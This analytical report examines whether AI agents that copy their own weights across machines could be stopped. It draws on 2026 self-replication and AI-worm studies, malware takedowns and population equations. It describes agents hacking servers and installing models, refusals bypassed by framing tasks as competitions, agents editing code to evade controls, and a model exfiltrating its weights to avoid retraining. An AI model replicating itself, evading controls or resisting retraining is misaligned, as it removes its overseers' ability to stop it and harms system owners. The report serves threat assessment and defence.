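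In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with the service. The Treasury said that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

Tornado Cash's pools kept working, but fewer people used them. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell 68% in the first 30 days. The main website went offline, GitHub removed the source code, and companies that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked access. GitHub restored the code the following month, after the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully publish it. Some of the people who assemble new blocks of Ethereum transactions also left out any that involved Tornado Cash. At the peak, they and others applying the same rule produced more than 70% of blocks. This hardly delayed a determined user, because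 a transaction excluded from three-quarters of blocks would wait four blocks on average, or 48 seconds.

Six users challenged the sanctions in court. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. On 26 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep anyone else from using them. It noted that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The court said Congress would have to fill any gap in the law.

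The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against two of the developers, though neither case affected the pools. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

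So a running program can be practically impossible for anyone to stop, though authorities can still drive away many of its users. An AI model couldn't currently run this way because Ethereum is far too slow. Qwen3.6-27B needs about 27 billion multiplications and as many additions to produce each word or part of a word. Ethereum charges 5 units of "gas" for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, which comes to about 216 billion units. At the end of 2025, Ethereum allowed 60 million units per block and added a block every 12 seconds, so one word would take about 12 hours. This estimate assumes the model uses all of Ethereum's capacity, and it leaves out the much larger amount of gas needed to read the weights.

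An agent running on an ordinary server could keep its money in a smart contract that nobody can freeze, or publish its current address on a blockchain as Kimwolf's developers do, but whoever controls the server could still turn the agent off.

### How far AI agents resemble malware

The most important similarity between published weights and Mirai's source code is that punishing the people who made them doesn't recall them, and shutting down one group of agents leaves everyone else free to start another. Like malware, agents also need machines, which somebody can switch off or clean. The comparison is weaker for how agents get their instructions, how much hardware they need and how quickly they might respond to a takedown.

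Most of the takedowns above worked by separating malware from its operator. A computer infected with Conficker that couldn't receive commands was close to harmless. An agent running on an open-weight model with a standing task, however, would carry on without its operator. Cutting it off from other agents might stop them from coordinating, but each would keep working.

Some agents depend on an operator's orders. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent that breaks into poorly secured servers running Docker, a program for packaging software. Its operators control the agent through the messaging service Telegram, so Telegram could interrupt their orders by closing the accounts they use, though they could open new ones.

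Remote removal would also be less dependable. Police could use Emotet's updates and the FBI could use PlugX's delete command because the malware was built to run commands from whoever controlled the right server. An agent's harness may have no such mechanism. But agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, and sometimes follow instructions they find there. Defenders might be able to use such instructions to get an agent to shut itself down, much as CrowdStrike exploited Sality's acceptance of unknown machines. This would be unreliable, since developers are trying to train models to ignore instructions from these sources.

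Hardware is a much bigger obstacle for agents than for malware. Mirai is well under a megabyte, so it fits on almost anything with an internet connection. Even compressed, Qwen3.6-27B needs several times the memory of a typical cheap TV box. Splitting a model across many boxes is possible but very slow, and Anthropic researchers estimated that two million Kimwolf devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

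An agent that needs a powerful GPU can run undetected on far fewer machines, because their owners are more likely to notice it. Conficker could stay on a home computer for six years because it barely affected the owner, whereas a data-centre GPU is expensive and someone is usually waiting to use it. Cleaning up infected GPU servers would probably take much less time than cleaning up Conficker did, though an agent might run for months on a neglected server in a university department.

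Agents may adapt to a takedown faster than malware, which relies on its developers to change it. Conficker's author responded to the first domain blocks within weeks, Kimwolf's developers had a new design in use within about two months, and Sality's operator couldn't fix the protocol at all. A capable agent could rewrite its own harness as soon as something stopped working. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they rebuilt their message board, but they did so on OpenAI's own machines and didn't have to find or pay for new hardware.

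Rapid changes could also cause problems for the agents. If each copy rewrote its own software, the copies might soon be unable to communicate, the kind of split Sality's operator would have faced with an update. Defenders would then have to deal with many slightly different agents instead of one botnet, and a flaw found in one might not exist in the next.

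## Agents that carry their own weights from machine to machine

A provider can stop an agent that uses its hosted model by refusing the agent's requests, wherever the rest of the agent's software is running. If an agent instead copies an open-weight model onto each machine it enters, no provider can do this, so someone has to find and stop each copy. In 2026 three groups of researchers built agents that spread this way, or carried out large parts of the process, on closed test networks. In each study, at least some of the copying depended on a company or server that somebody could have cut off.

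### Malware that runs on someone else's model

In November 2025 Google described two pieces of malware that used language models while they ran. One, a script called PROMPTFLUX, sent its own source code to Google's Gemini and asked for a version that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise. The script was still experimental, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Without Gemini, a copy of PROMPTFLUX could still run but could no longer rewrite itself.

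Hackers linked to the Russian government used the other, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal said the hackers used an AI model to generate malware instructions in real time, in a passage that a reader quoted under *AI as Cyberattacker*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator, but in the background it sent requests to a model and ran whatever commands came back to collect documents from the victim's computer.

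PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose weights anyone can download, but the malware didn't carry those weights. It reached the model through a service on Hugging Face, using access keys that Hugging Face could block. Blocking them would have stopped the malware from getting commands, even though the weights were public. The hackers could then have looked for new keys or run Qwen on their own server, which investigators could have looked for.

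OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps each agent's personality and memory in a few text files. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* points out that such an agent could reproduce by copying only those files, though it would then rely more on outside resources. The files are small enough to transfer almost instantly, whereas the uncompressed weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up about 54 gigabytes. But every copy would need access to a model. If a thousand copies used one company's model, that company could stop them all, provided it could distinguish their requests from other users' requests.

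### Making a copy that works

Palisade's study, published in May, tested whether agents could copy a model to another machine. Each run began with an agent on one machine, while a second ran a web application with a single planted security flaw. Palisade prompted the agent to break in, find login details and install a full copy of the model and its harness. A run counted as successful only if the model on the second machine answered a request.

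| Model directing the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

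Refusals greatly affect these rates. Counting every run, including refusals, GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B only 7%. Refusals were also erratic, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refusing 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues could often get past a refusal by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away, so they offer little protection once the weights are public. The provider of a hosted model can strengthen its refusals later or close the user's account.

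Breaking in was usually easier than getting a copy running. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse and copied the weights across in 32 of them, but only six ended with a model that answered. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in 27 runs and got the model running in 16. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. A better harness might fix both problems. Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, did far better with the same harness. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released even stronger models, so Palisade's success rates for hosted models are probably too low by now.

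Installing a model is harder on unfamiliar hardware, because the right software depends on the chip, the operating system and the drivers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this step at Anthropic by having a 9-billion-parameter model install inference software on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. According to Wallstreetcn, the installer was Qwen3.5-9B and it set up Llama 3.1-8B. The hardware ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist board, to a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card.

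Ordinary malware can carry instructions for several types of device, but someone has to write them beforehand. A model can read an error message and try something else. It can also pass on what it learns. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Anyone removing such an agent would therefore want to find the notes as well as the copies. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when agents used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

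### From one machine to many

Palisade rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, to test whether a copy could make further copies. Each of the three target servers, those outside Canada, had a different type of flaw. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server with one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American server, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next copy to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

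The agents didn't have to search for victims because Palisade had set up each server so that the name in the prompt led to the next one. The demonstration was also a single chain, so it shows that three copies in a row are possible but not how often an agent would manage it. In repeated tests on one machine, with software containers standing in for separate servers, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps, excluding refusals. If each step allowed only one attempt and the steps were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

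Palisade ended the experiment while the last copy could still attack. This was simple because Palisade rented all four servers. Anyone trying to stop the copies without Palisade's help would have had to contact three cloud companies, one of which supplied both the American and the Finnish server. Shutting down only the first server would have left three copies running.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test on a larger network. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, simulated a company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of fifteen runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days.

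On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and launched working copies of its agent on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It spread through up to seven generations of copies. Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, and most failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. The worm made up for these failures by trying again. When one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could attack it later with a different approach, so a defender who saw and blocked a single attack would have had little reason to think the machine was safe.

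The researchers also included flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given access to public documents about these flaws, the agents took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This weakens patching, which was one of the best defenses against earlier worms. The first version of Conficker got in through a single Windows flaw, so Microsoft's patch was enough to keep it out. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB drives, but their author had to build in each method beforehand. An agent that can look up flaws published this week isn't limited to methods chosen in advance, so patching one flaw blocks only the attacks that use it.

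Sometimes an agent edited its own code to get around security controls on its machine. Guan and colleagues had expected that software inside a machine could not reliably contain an agent with control of that machine, so they put their restrictions on the physical servers underneath. They also checked each machine independently instead of trusting the worm's own logs. A cloud company can similarly shut down a rented virtual machine from the physical server, whatever the agent has done to the software inside.

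Zhou and Freeman used a smaller network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, with a firewall around them and a worm on one. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and Wallstreetcn reports that it reached seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

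### What directed the copying and what spread

In many of these tests, one model made the decisions and a different model ended up on the new machines. This affects who could have stopped the spread.

| Test | Model making the decisions | Where it ran | What the agent installed | How to prevent further copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, with Qwen | Qwen | The machine it attacked from | The same model | Stop every copy |
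| Palisade, with Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Cut off Opus and stop the Qwen copies |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | An open-weight model from 2025 | A shared pool of GPUs | The worm's software, without a model | Turn off the pool |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | GLM-5.2 | A separate server | An 8-billion-parameter model | Turn off the server |

Opus 4.6 couldn't copy its own weights because they never left Anthropic's control. It spread Qwen's weights instead. If Anthropic had closed the account halfway through such a campaign, Opus would have made no more copies. The Qwen copies already in place would have kept running, and with a suitable harness and prompt they could have gone on attacking, though much less effectively than Opus. Closing the account would have slowed the spread a good deal without ending it.

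GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its developer could not have revoked it. But it was too large for the emulated devices, and according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), it ran on a separate server while it directed the copying. Whoever controlled that server could have stopped the spread by shutting it down. The small models on the eight devices would have kept running, but no open-weight model of that size had completed the whole process, so they would probably have stayed idle until they received requests.

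Zhou and Freeman warn that a future agent whose own model fits on the cheap devices it infects would be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to shut off. Their test still had a central point, but they expect that gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at the same rate, one should match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, though Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. It is based on a trend in general capability scores, which do not directly measure success in attacks, as 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes.

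The Toronto worm relied on a central pool for a more practical reason. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated companies at once, so in the main runs a shared pool answered all the agents' requests. Those runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could keep running on captured GPUs. The researchers tested that separately, on machines with real GPUs attached, and the worm installed its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They argue that the pool didn't inflate the number of machines the worm reached, because in a real attack a copy could fall back on GPUs captured earlier, but they accept that it may have made the spread look faster than it would have been.

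Even a version with no shared pool would depend on some machines more than others. Only five of the 33 machines in the simulated company counted as having GPUs, so copies on the other 28 would have to send their requests to a GPU machine inside or outside the company. If defenders took all the company's GPU machines offline and blocked traffic to those outside, the remaining copies would have no model to run on. They would be like machines infected with Conficker after it lost contact with its author. So Guan and colleagues can't be right that the worm would survive the loss of any subset of infected machines by sharing the work among the rest. Defenders would still have to find every GPU the worm was using, but a company usually knows where its GPUs are, partly because they are expensive.

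In most successful runs of the Palisade tests, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it started on. In a smaller share, it worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. If Hugging Face had delisted Qwen, these agents would only have been delayed, because they could still have copied the weights directly.

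Leaving the download page up might even help investigators, because the site can record the network address of each machine that fetches a file. An agent that downloads its weights would then leave a record with a company that investigators can contact. If it instead copies the weights directly from one machine to another, it leaves no such record outside those machines and the networks between them. With a popular model, though, investigators would have to find the suspicious downloads among a huge number of ordinary ones.

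### The hardware a copy needs

A model needs enough memory for all its weights, but its speed depends largely on how many of them it uses for each token, the word or part of a word that it produces at each step. Some models use only a fraction. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token, which is what "A10B" means. All 122 billion still have to be in memory, so it needs two H100s, while Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all its weights for every token, needs only one A100. The model in the Toronto worm also fitted on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

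This requirement greatly limits the possible targets. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for a real worm of this type would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and can be broken into. They didn't test that search.

Zhou and Freeman tried to avoid the bottleneck by not using GPUs. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across fifteen Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Each box ran two layers, which are successive stages of the model's computation, and passed its result to the next box. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. The researchers split the model themselves, so this part of the study showed that a model can run on such devices but did not show that it can install itself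 on them.

At that speed, according to 虎嗅网, setting up one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours. That is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Palisade's agents took an hour or less on data-centre GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful open-weight model in Palisade's tests, would probably run six or seven times more slowly than Gemma on the same boxes because it uses many more parameters per token. One set-up would then take about three to six weeks.

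A model small enough for a single cheap device would be faster but much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the TV boxes has. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one evening's experiment, not a benchmark, but a model that has trouble keeping to such a short list is unlikely to take over a network.

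Splitting a model also makes each copy easier to interrupt. Unplugging one TV box would stop the copy using it until another box took over its layers. Wallstreetcn writes that this would hardly affect the network as a whole, which may be right for a network of thousands of copies. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all fifteen would be available together only about 46% of the time. A worm could keep spare boxes ready for each part of the model, but it would then have to infect more devices for every working copy.

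#### Checking the Kimwolf estimate

Wallstreetcn also gives the calculation behind Zhou and Freeman's estimate that two million Kimwolf devices would match about 40 H100s. The devices would run about 133,000 copies of the model, one for each group of fifteen, and produce 80,000 tokens a second in total.

The number of copies is right, but the total doesn't follow from the measured speed. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, which is equivalent to 26 H100s on the same conversion. To reach 80,000 tokens a second, each copy would need to produce 0.6.

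The higher figure could be justified, because a group that handles one request at a time has only one of its fifteen boxes working at any moment. Handling several requests at once could produce more in total, although no single agent would run faster. But the test boxes shared one local network, while Kimwolf's devices were in different homes. If each of the fifteen steps took an extra 50 milliseconds over the internet, the speed would fall to 0.30 tokens a second and the total to about 40,000.

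All of these figures are small for two million devices. At the prices in the Palisade study, anyone could rent 40 H100s for $100–160 an hour. A fugitive agent would pay nothing for the TV boxes, and no cloud company could turn them off, but it would run very slowly on them.

### How easy the test networks were

The Anthropic study drew the strongest public criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". His reasons, as Nolan reports them, were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the prompt included an instruction to spread, and that anyone could access the target machines without a password. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections.

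Zhou and Freeman had already conceded part of Kurtzer's complaint. They wrote that leaving out the password made their result an upper bound on success in the real world, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They claimed that small models may be months away from the necessary ability. Kurtzer's complaint is a fair criticism of the post's title, and even more so of some of the coverage.

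The missing password is a realistic assumption for TV boxes, though it would be a poor one for a company's servers. Many of the boxes in Kimwolf had the same weakness, although its operators first had to get into people's home networks, a step that the Anthropic test skipped.

Palisade's targets were easy in other ways. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. Each also stored its login details inside the web application, which real sites rarely do, and the prompt gave the target's address. Air and colleagues list all of this, but reply that other research already shows models getting better at breaking in, and that their own contribution is what happens afterwards, when an agent installs itself and carries on. This is a reasonable defence of the study, but the success rates still can't be applied to ordinary servers.

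Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues say that a real company would have well-protected machines mixed in with the weak ones. In their view, these limits affect how mature their worm is rather than whether this kind of threat exists. That answers doubts about whether such a worm is possible, but it is less useful for judging whether a company could stop one, because the study removed most of the tools the company would use.

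The researchers also made their worm easier to deal with than a criminal would, giving it no way to hide its activity or resist removal. A restart might therefore have cleared an infected machine, as with Mirai, though another copy could have infected it again. A real attacker would have a stealthier worm but face better defences, and the experiment can't show which difference would matter more.

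Another objection is that the weights are too large to copy unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that cybersecurity experts expected anyone monitoring a company network to notice hundreds of gigabytes moving across it. The largest model that Palisade's agents copied was smaller, at about 119 gigabytes, but sending it would still fill a gigabit connection for 16 minutes. Air and colleagues answer that transfers of this size are routine where people work with AI models, and that their agents used several transfer methods, so there was no fixed pattern to look for.

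Which side is right probably depends on the victim. A transfer that would alarm a law firm's administrators might not stand out at an AI company or in a university computing cluster, and most of the suitable GPUs are in places like these. A worm built like the Toronto one could further reduce the traffic by sending weights only to machines with GPUs. The other machines receive a much smaller program but have to stay in contact with a GPU machine, and defenders could look for that traffic.

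Kurtzer's objection that the agents were told to spread is a serious point against the idea that today's agents will start copying themselves on their own initiative, but it applies to only some versions of the worry. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

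The objection doesn't apply to someone who releases a worm on purpose, because they can write the instruction themselves. But they might not be able to stop the worm later. In Palisade's chain, each copy received the original prompt and needed nothing more from the person who wrote it, so arresting that person would not have stopped the copies. A cautious author could include a command that shuts down every copy. Defenders who discovered the command might be able to use it too, as the FBI did with the delete command in PlugX.

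## Whether copies can be stopped faster than new ones start

Palisade could easily stop its chain of copies because it had rented every server. If the copies had been on strangers' machines, defenders would have had to find each one while the others kept copying themselves and people started new ones from the public weights.

### A simple equation for the number of copies

The equation below is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured these rates outside a test network. N is the number of running instances, and b is the number of copies each one makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of running instances that stop per day. The relaunch rate, i, is the number of instances that people start per day from public weights. N then changes at this rate:

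dN/dt = i + (b − d)N

Suppose each running instance starts new ones at rate b and is stopped at rate d, while outside sources start instances at a constant rate i. If b is greater than d, the number of running instances grows exponentially. If d is greater, the number settles at i/(d − b), where starts and stops balance. Stopping instances faster raises d. Withdrawing the model, if that were possible, would bring i to zero.

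Ordinary agents don't copy themselves, so for them b is zero and the population settles at i/d. In the earlier example, defenders stop twenty agents a day while thirty new ones start. If those twenty are a tenth of 200 running agents, and defenders keep stopping a tenth each day, the population levels off at 300, when they are stopping thirty a day. It grows without limit only if defenders can't stop more than twenty a day.

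The number of running agents is harder to reduce when they copy themselves. If their number doubles every three days when nobody interferes, b is about 0.231, and the population shrinks only if copies last less than 4.3 days on average. If a copy's risk of being stopped is the same every day, half of any group must be stopped in less than the three-day doubling time. The table starts with 100 copies and assumes that nobody relaunches any.

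| Time in which half of a group of copies stops | d | What the population does | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies stop | 0 | Doubles every 3 days | About 102,000 |
| 122 days | 0.006 | Doubles every 3.1 days | About 86,000 |
| 14 days | 0.050 | Doubles every 3.8 days | About 23,000 |
| 10 days | 0.069 | Doubles every 4.3 days | About 13,000 |
| 3 days | 0.231 | Stays level | 100 |
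| 1.4 days | 0.5 | Halves every 2.6 days | Probably none |

If people also start ten instances a day and d is 0.5, the number running stays at about 37 indefinitely. Defenders stop about 19 a day, while people launch ten and the agents make about nine. If people stopped launching instances, the number running would fall below one in about two weeks.

Ending launches from stored weights helps much less when copies multiply faster than defenders stop them (b > d). If half of the copies stop within 14 days, ten launches a day would put a population that began with one copy about three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be, but would not change its growth rate. Deleting every stored file of weights would not end that growth, because the running copies would still have their own.

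### How fast copies might spread

Zhou and Freeman say a worm on cheap household devices may be slow, "with a doubling time of days", but they don't give an exact rate. If setting up one copy on TV boxes takes 71 to 150 hours, as estimated from their measured speed, a doubling time of three days is towards the fast end.

Palisade's figure of 30 to 60 minutes per copy is much shorter, but it applies only when the agent already has a suitable target. If every copy could make another each hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day. The agents would run out of servers with powerful GPUs long before that. The time spent looking for the next server and the number of failed attempts would affect b far more than the time spent copying.

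The Toronto worm provides a figure between these two. It spread from one machine to about 20 others in a week, doubling about every 1.6 days on average. That network was an easy target, but even so, a doubling time of three days is not an extreme assumption for a future worm. Nobody can say on today's evidence whether it is the right one.

### How long copies might last

For comparison, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

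These are times to detection, and a company still has to remove the intruder afterwards. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Assuming that half of the copies stop within 14 days may therefore be too optimistic.

But an AI agent may be easier to notice than a spy, who can wait quietly for weeks after getting in. An agent that carries its own weights has to move a large file and keep a GPU busy. Air and colleagues also list new inference software and network scans among other signs. A company that finds one copy will usually search for others, so one alert could lead it to stop dozens of copies.

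Few people check what a TV box is doing, so copies there could last much longer. Some would still stop without anyone noticing them, because an owner who replaces an old box also removes whatever part of a copy was running on it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts an exhausted computing budget or lost access as a loss, just like a deliberate shutdown.

#### When some copies are much harder to find

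An average removal rate can obscure the cases that take longest to remove. Mandiant attributes much of the rise in its median to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on network-edge devices that security software doesn't monitor.

Suppose that 95 of 100 copies are easy to find, with d at 0.5, and the other five are hidden in places where half of copies last for 122 days. Suppose also that any copies the hidden ones make are hidden too. The total falls to about 38 in six days, so defenders could reasonably think they were winning. By about day 13 it has risen past 100, and nearly all the copies are hidden.

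Even if hidden copies were no more likely than others to produce hidden copies, the population could still grow. If each new copy landed at random in a place where it was easy or hard to detect, growth would continue as long as more than about 1.3% landed in the hard places. A copy there would last 176 days on average, long enough to make about forty others. The population could therefore grow even with a median time to detection of under two days.

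The main reason for doubt is that the badly monitored devices in Mandiant's cases include routers and VPN equipment, which couldn't hold a large model. But an agent might leave a small program on one of them and use it to get back into a GPU server after someone cleans the server.

### What earlier worms suggest

Researchers have used equations of this kind to model computer worms since Code Red infected Microsoft web servers in 2001. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* describes a worm like Code Red's second version, in which 360,000 machines are vulnerable and each infected machine at first infects 1.8 others an hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 23 minutes. Starting from one machine, such a worm would reach half of the vulnerable machines in about seven hours.

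Growth then slows because more and more of the machines that the worm tries already have it. To include this, let M be the greatest number of copies that the vulnerable machines could support:

dN/dt = i + bN(1 − N/M) − dN

Without relaunches, and with b greater than d, the population settles at M(1 − d/b). The two million devices in Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the model that Zhou and Freeman split across fifteen boxes. With a three-day doubling time and half of the copies stopping within 14 days, the population would settle at about 105,000, so a shortage of machines would limit the population but still leave it very large.

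#### Securing the machines

Defenders could do more by reducing the number of vulnerable machines. With the same rates, each early copy makes an average of about 4.7 others (b/d) before it stops. If the copies choose targets at random and owners secure more than about 79% of the vulnerable devices, each copy makes fewer than one other on average, and the number of copies falls. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out what share of people need a vaccine.

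Cleaning a machine isn't enough for this purpose, because surviving copies can take it over again, as Guan and colleagues say of their worm. Somebody has to close the flaw as well, and several things make 79% a difficult target:

- Attackers often move before there is anything to install. According to Kutscher, the average flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 came under attack about a week before its patch was available.
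- Shops keep selling insecure devices. Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, describes a manufacturer, Videostrong, that planted the backdoor itself and sold criminals access.
- Air and colleagues expect more servers to have suitable GPUs and capable models to need less hardware, so M may grow for both reasons.

The BADBOX botnets show how many vulnerable devices already exist. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than ten million Android devices by April 2025, and that defenders cut off more than 500,000 of them from their control servers. Version 3.0 has since appeared on streaming boxes, phones and tablets.

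#### Whether defenders can keep up

A constant d means that defenders stop twice as many copies when twice as many are running. People who answer alerts by hand can't do this for long. During the Code Red outbreak, the number of patched machines rose steadily, by about 15,000 in eight hours. Even if every patch had gone to an infected machine, patching at that pace would have fallen behind new infections once roughly 1,000 machines were infected, about four hours after the first.

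The agent equation can include the same limit. If defenders can stop at most 100 copies a day, people launch ten more each day, and copies double every three days, defenders can shrink a population only while it is below about 390. Above that number, it keeps growing. At the same rates, noticing a population a week earlier can determine whether it falls to zero or grows into the thousands.

One possible response is to make the defence spread too. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* proposes that each patched machine pass the patch on to others. In its simulations, this greatly reduced the number of infections and the time needed to contain them, but nobody had built the system. For AI worms, Guan and colleagues similarly suggest adapting their own agent to find and fix flaws before an attacker does. Companies would have to trust such an agent with access to their machines.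 It could also be slower than the attacker, because it would have to avoid breaking servers that people are using.

### Takedowns that remove many copies at once

The equation treats removals as happening at a steady rate, but defenders often prepare for months and then act in a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced that Google and its partners had dismantled Videostrong's botnet of 1.3 million set-top boxes.

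A fast-growing population of copies can recover quickly from even a large takedown. In 2020, companies shut down 94% of TrickBot's core servers. If defenders stopped the same share of a model's copies, a population that doubles every three days would be back to its old size in about 12 days. If monthly takedowns were the only defense, each would have to remove 99.9% of the copies to keep the population level. TrickBot's operators took months to rebuild, so takedowns worked better against them than they would against copies that rebuild by themselves.

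A large takedown is more useful if it leaves only a handful of copies, because those may then die out by chance. The equation gives an average, which may mislead when there are only one or two copies. For this reason, Rohloff and colleagues used a model that includes chance for the early stage of a worm, according to *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010), which cites their work. With a three-day doubling time and half of the copies stopping within 14 days, a single copy has about a 21% chance of dying out along with all its descendants. With five copies, the chance that all five lines die out is about one in 2,000.

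### When larger groups are more capable

So far, b has not depended on how many copies are running. Crawley and Tanaka argue that it may rise as the group grows, because agents can divide up the search for ways into new machines and share what they find. Their equation for agents that work alone is close to the one above with relaunches left out. Whether such agents multiply depends only on how capable each one is and how quickly they are lost.

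For agents that work together, the chance that an attempt to add more agents succeeds is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ that someone has tested, and β measures how much agents gain from working together. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to replace its losses. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Yet this is enough to create a threshold at about 463 agents. A smaller group dies out, while a larger one grows without limit, although the individual agents are the same.

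Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Defenders wouldn't have to find every copy, because a group pushed below the threshold would decline by itself. Faster removal also raises the threshold, in this example from 463 to about 2,900 when losses increase by a quarter. But people who launch enough agents at once could put a group above a threshold that it would never have reached from a few copies.

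The threshold is just as sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. Doubling it to 0.07 would lower the threshold to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka don't offer their theory as a precise prediction. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They want companies to increase the number of agents gradually and measure how the group's abilities change.

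Some evidence suggests that agents can cooperate in this way. Copies of the Toronto worm reserved targets so that two of them wouldn't attack the same machine, and they shared stolen passwords through a common store. OpenAI's agents used their message board for similar purposes. But defenders can look for a shared store and shut it down, and a larger group will probably attract more attention. Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss rate constant but accept that it may rise with population size. If it rose fast enough, there would be an upper limit as well as a lower one.

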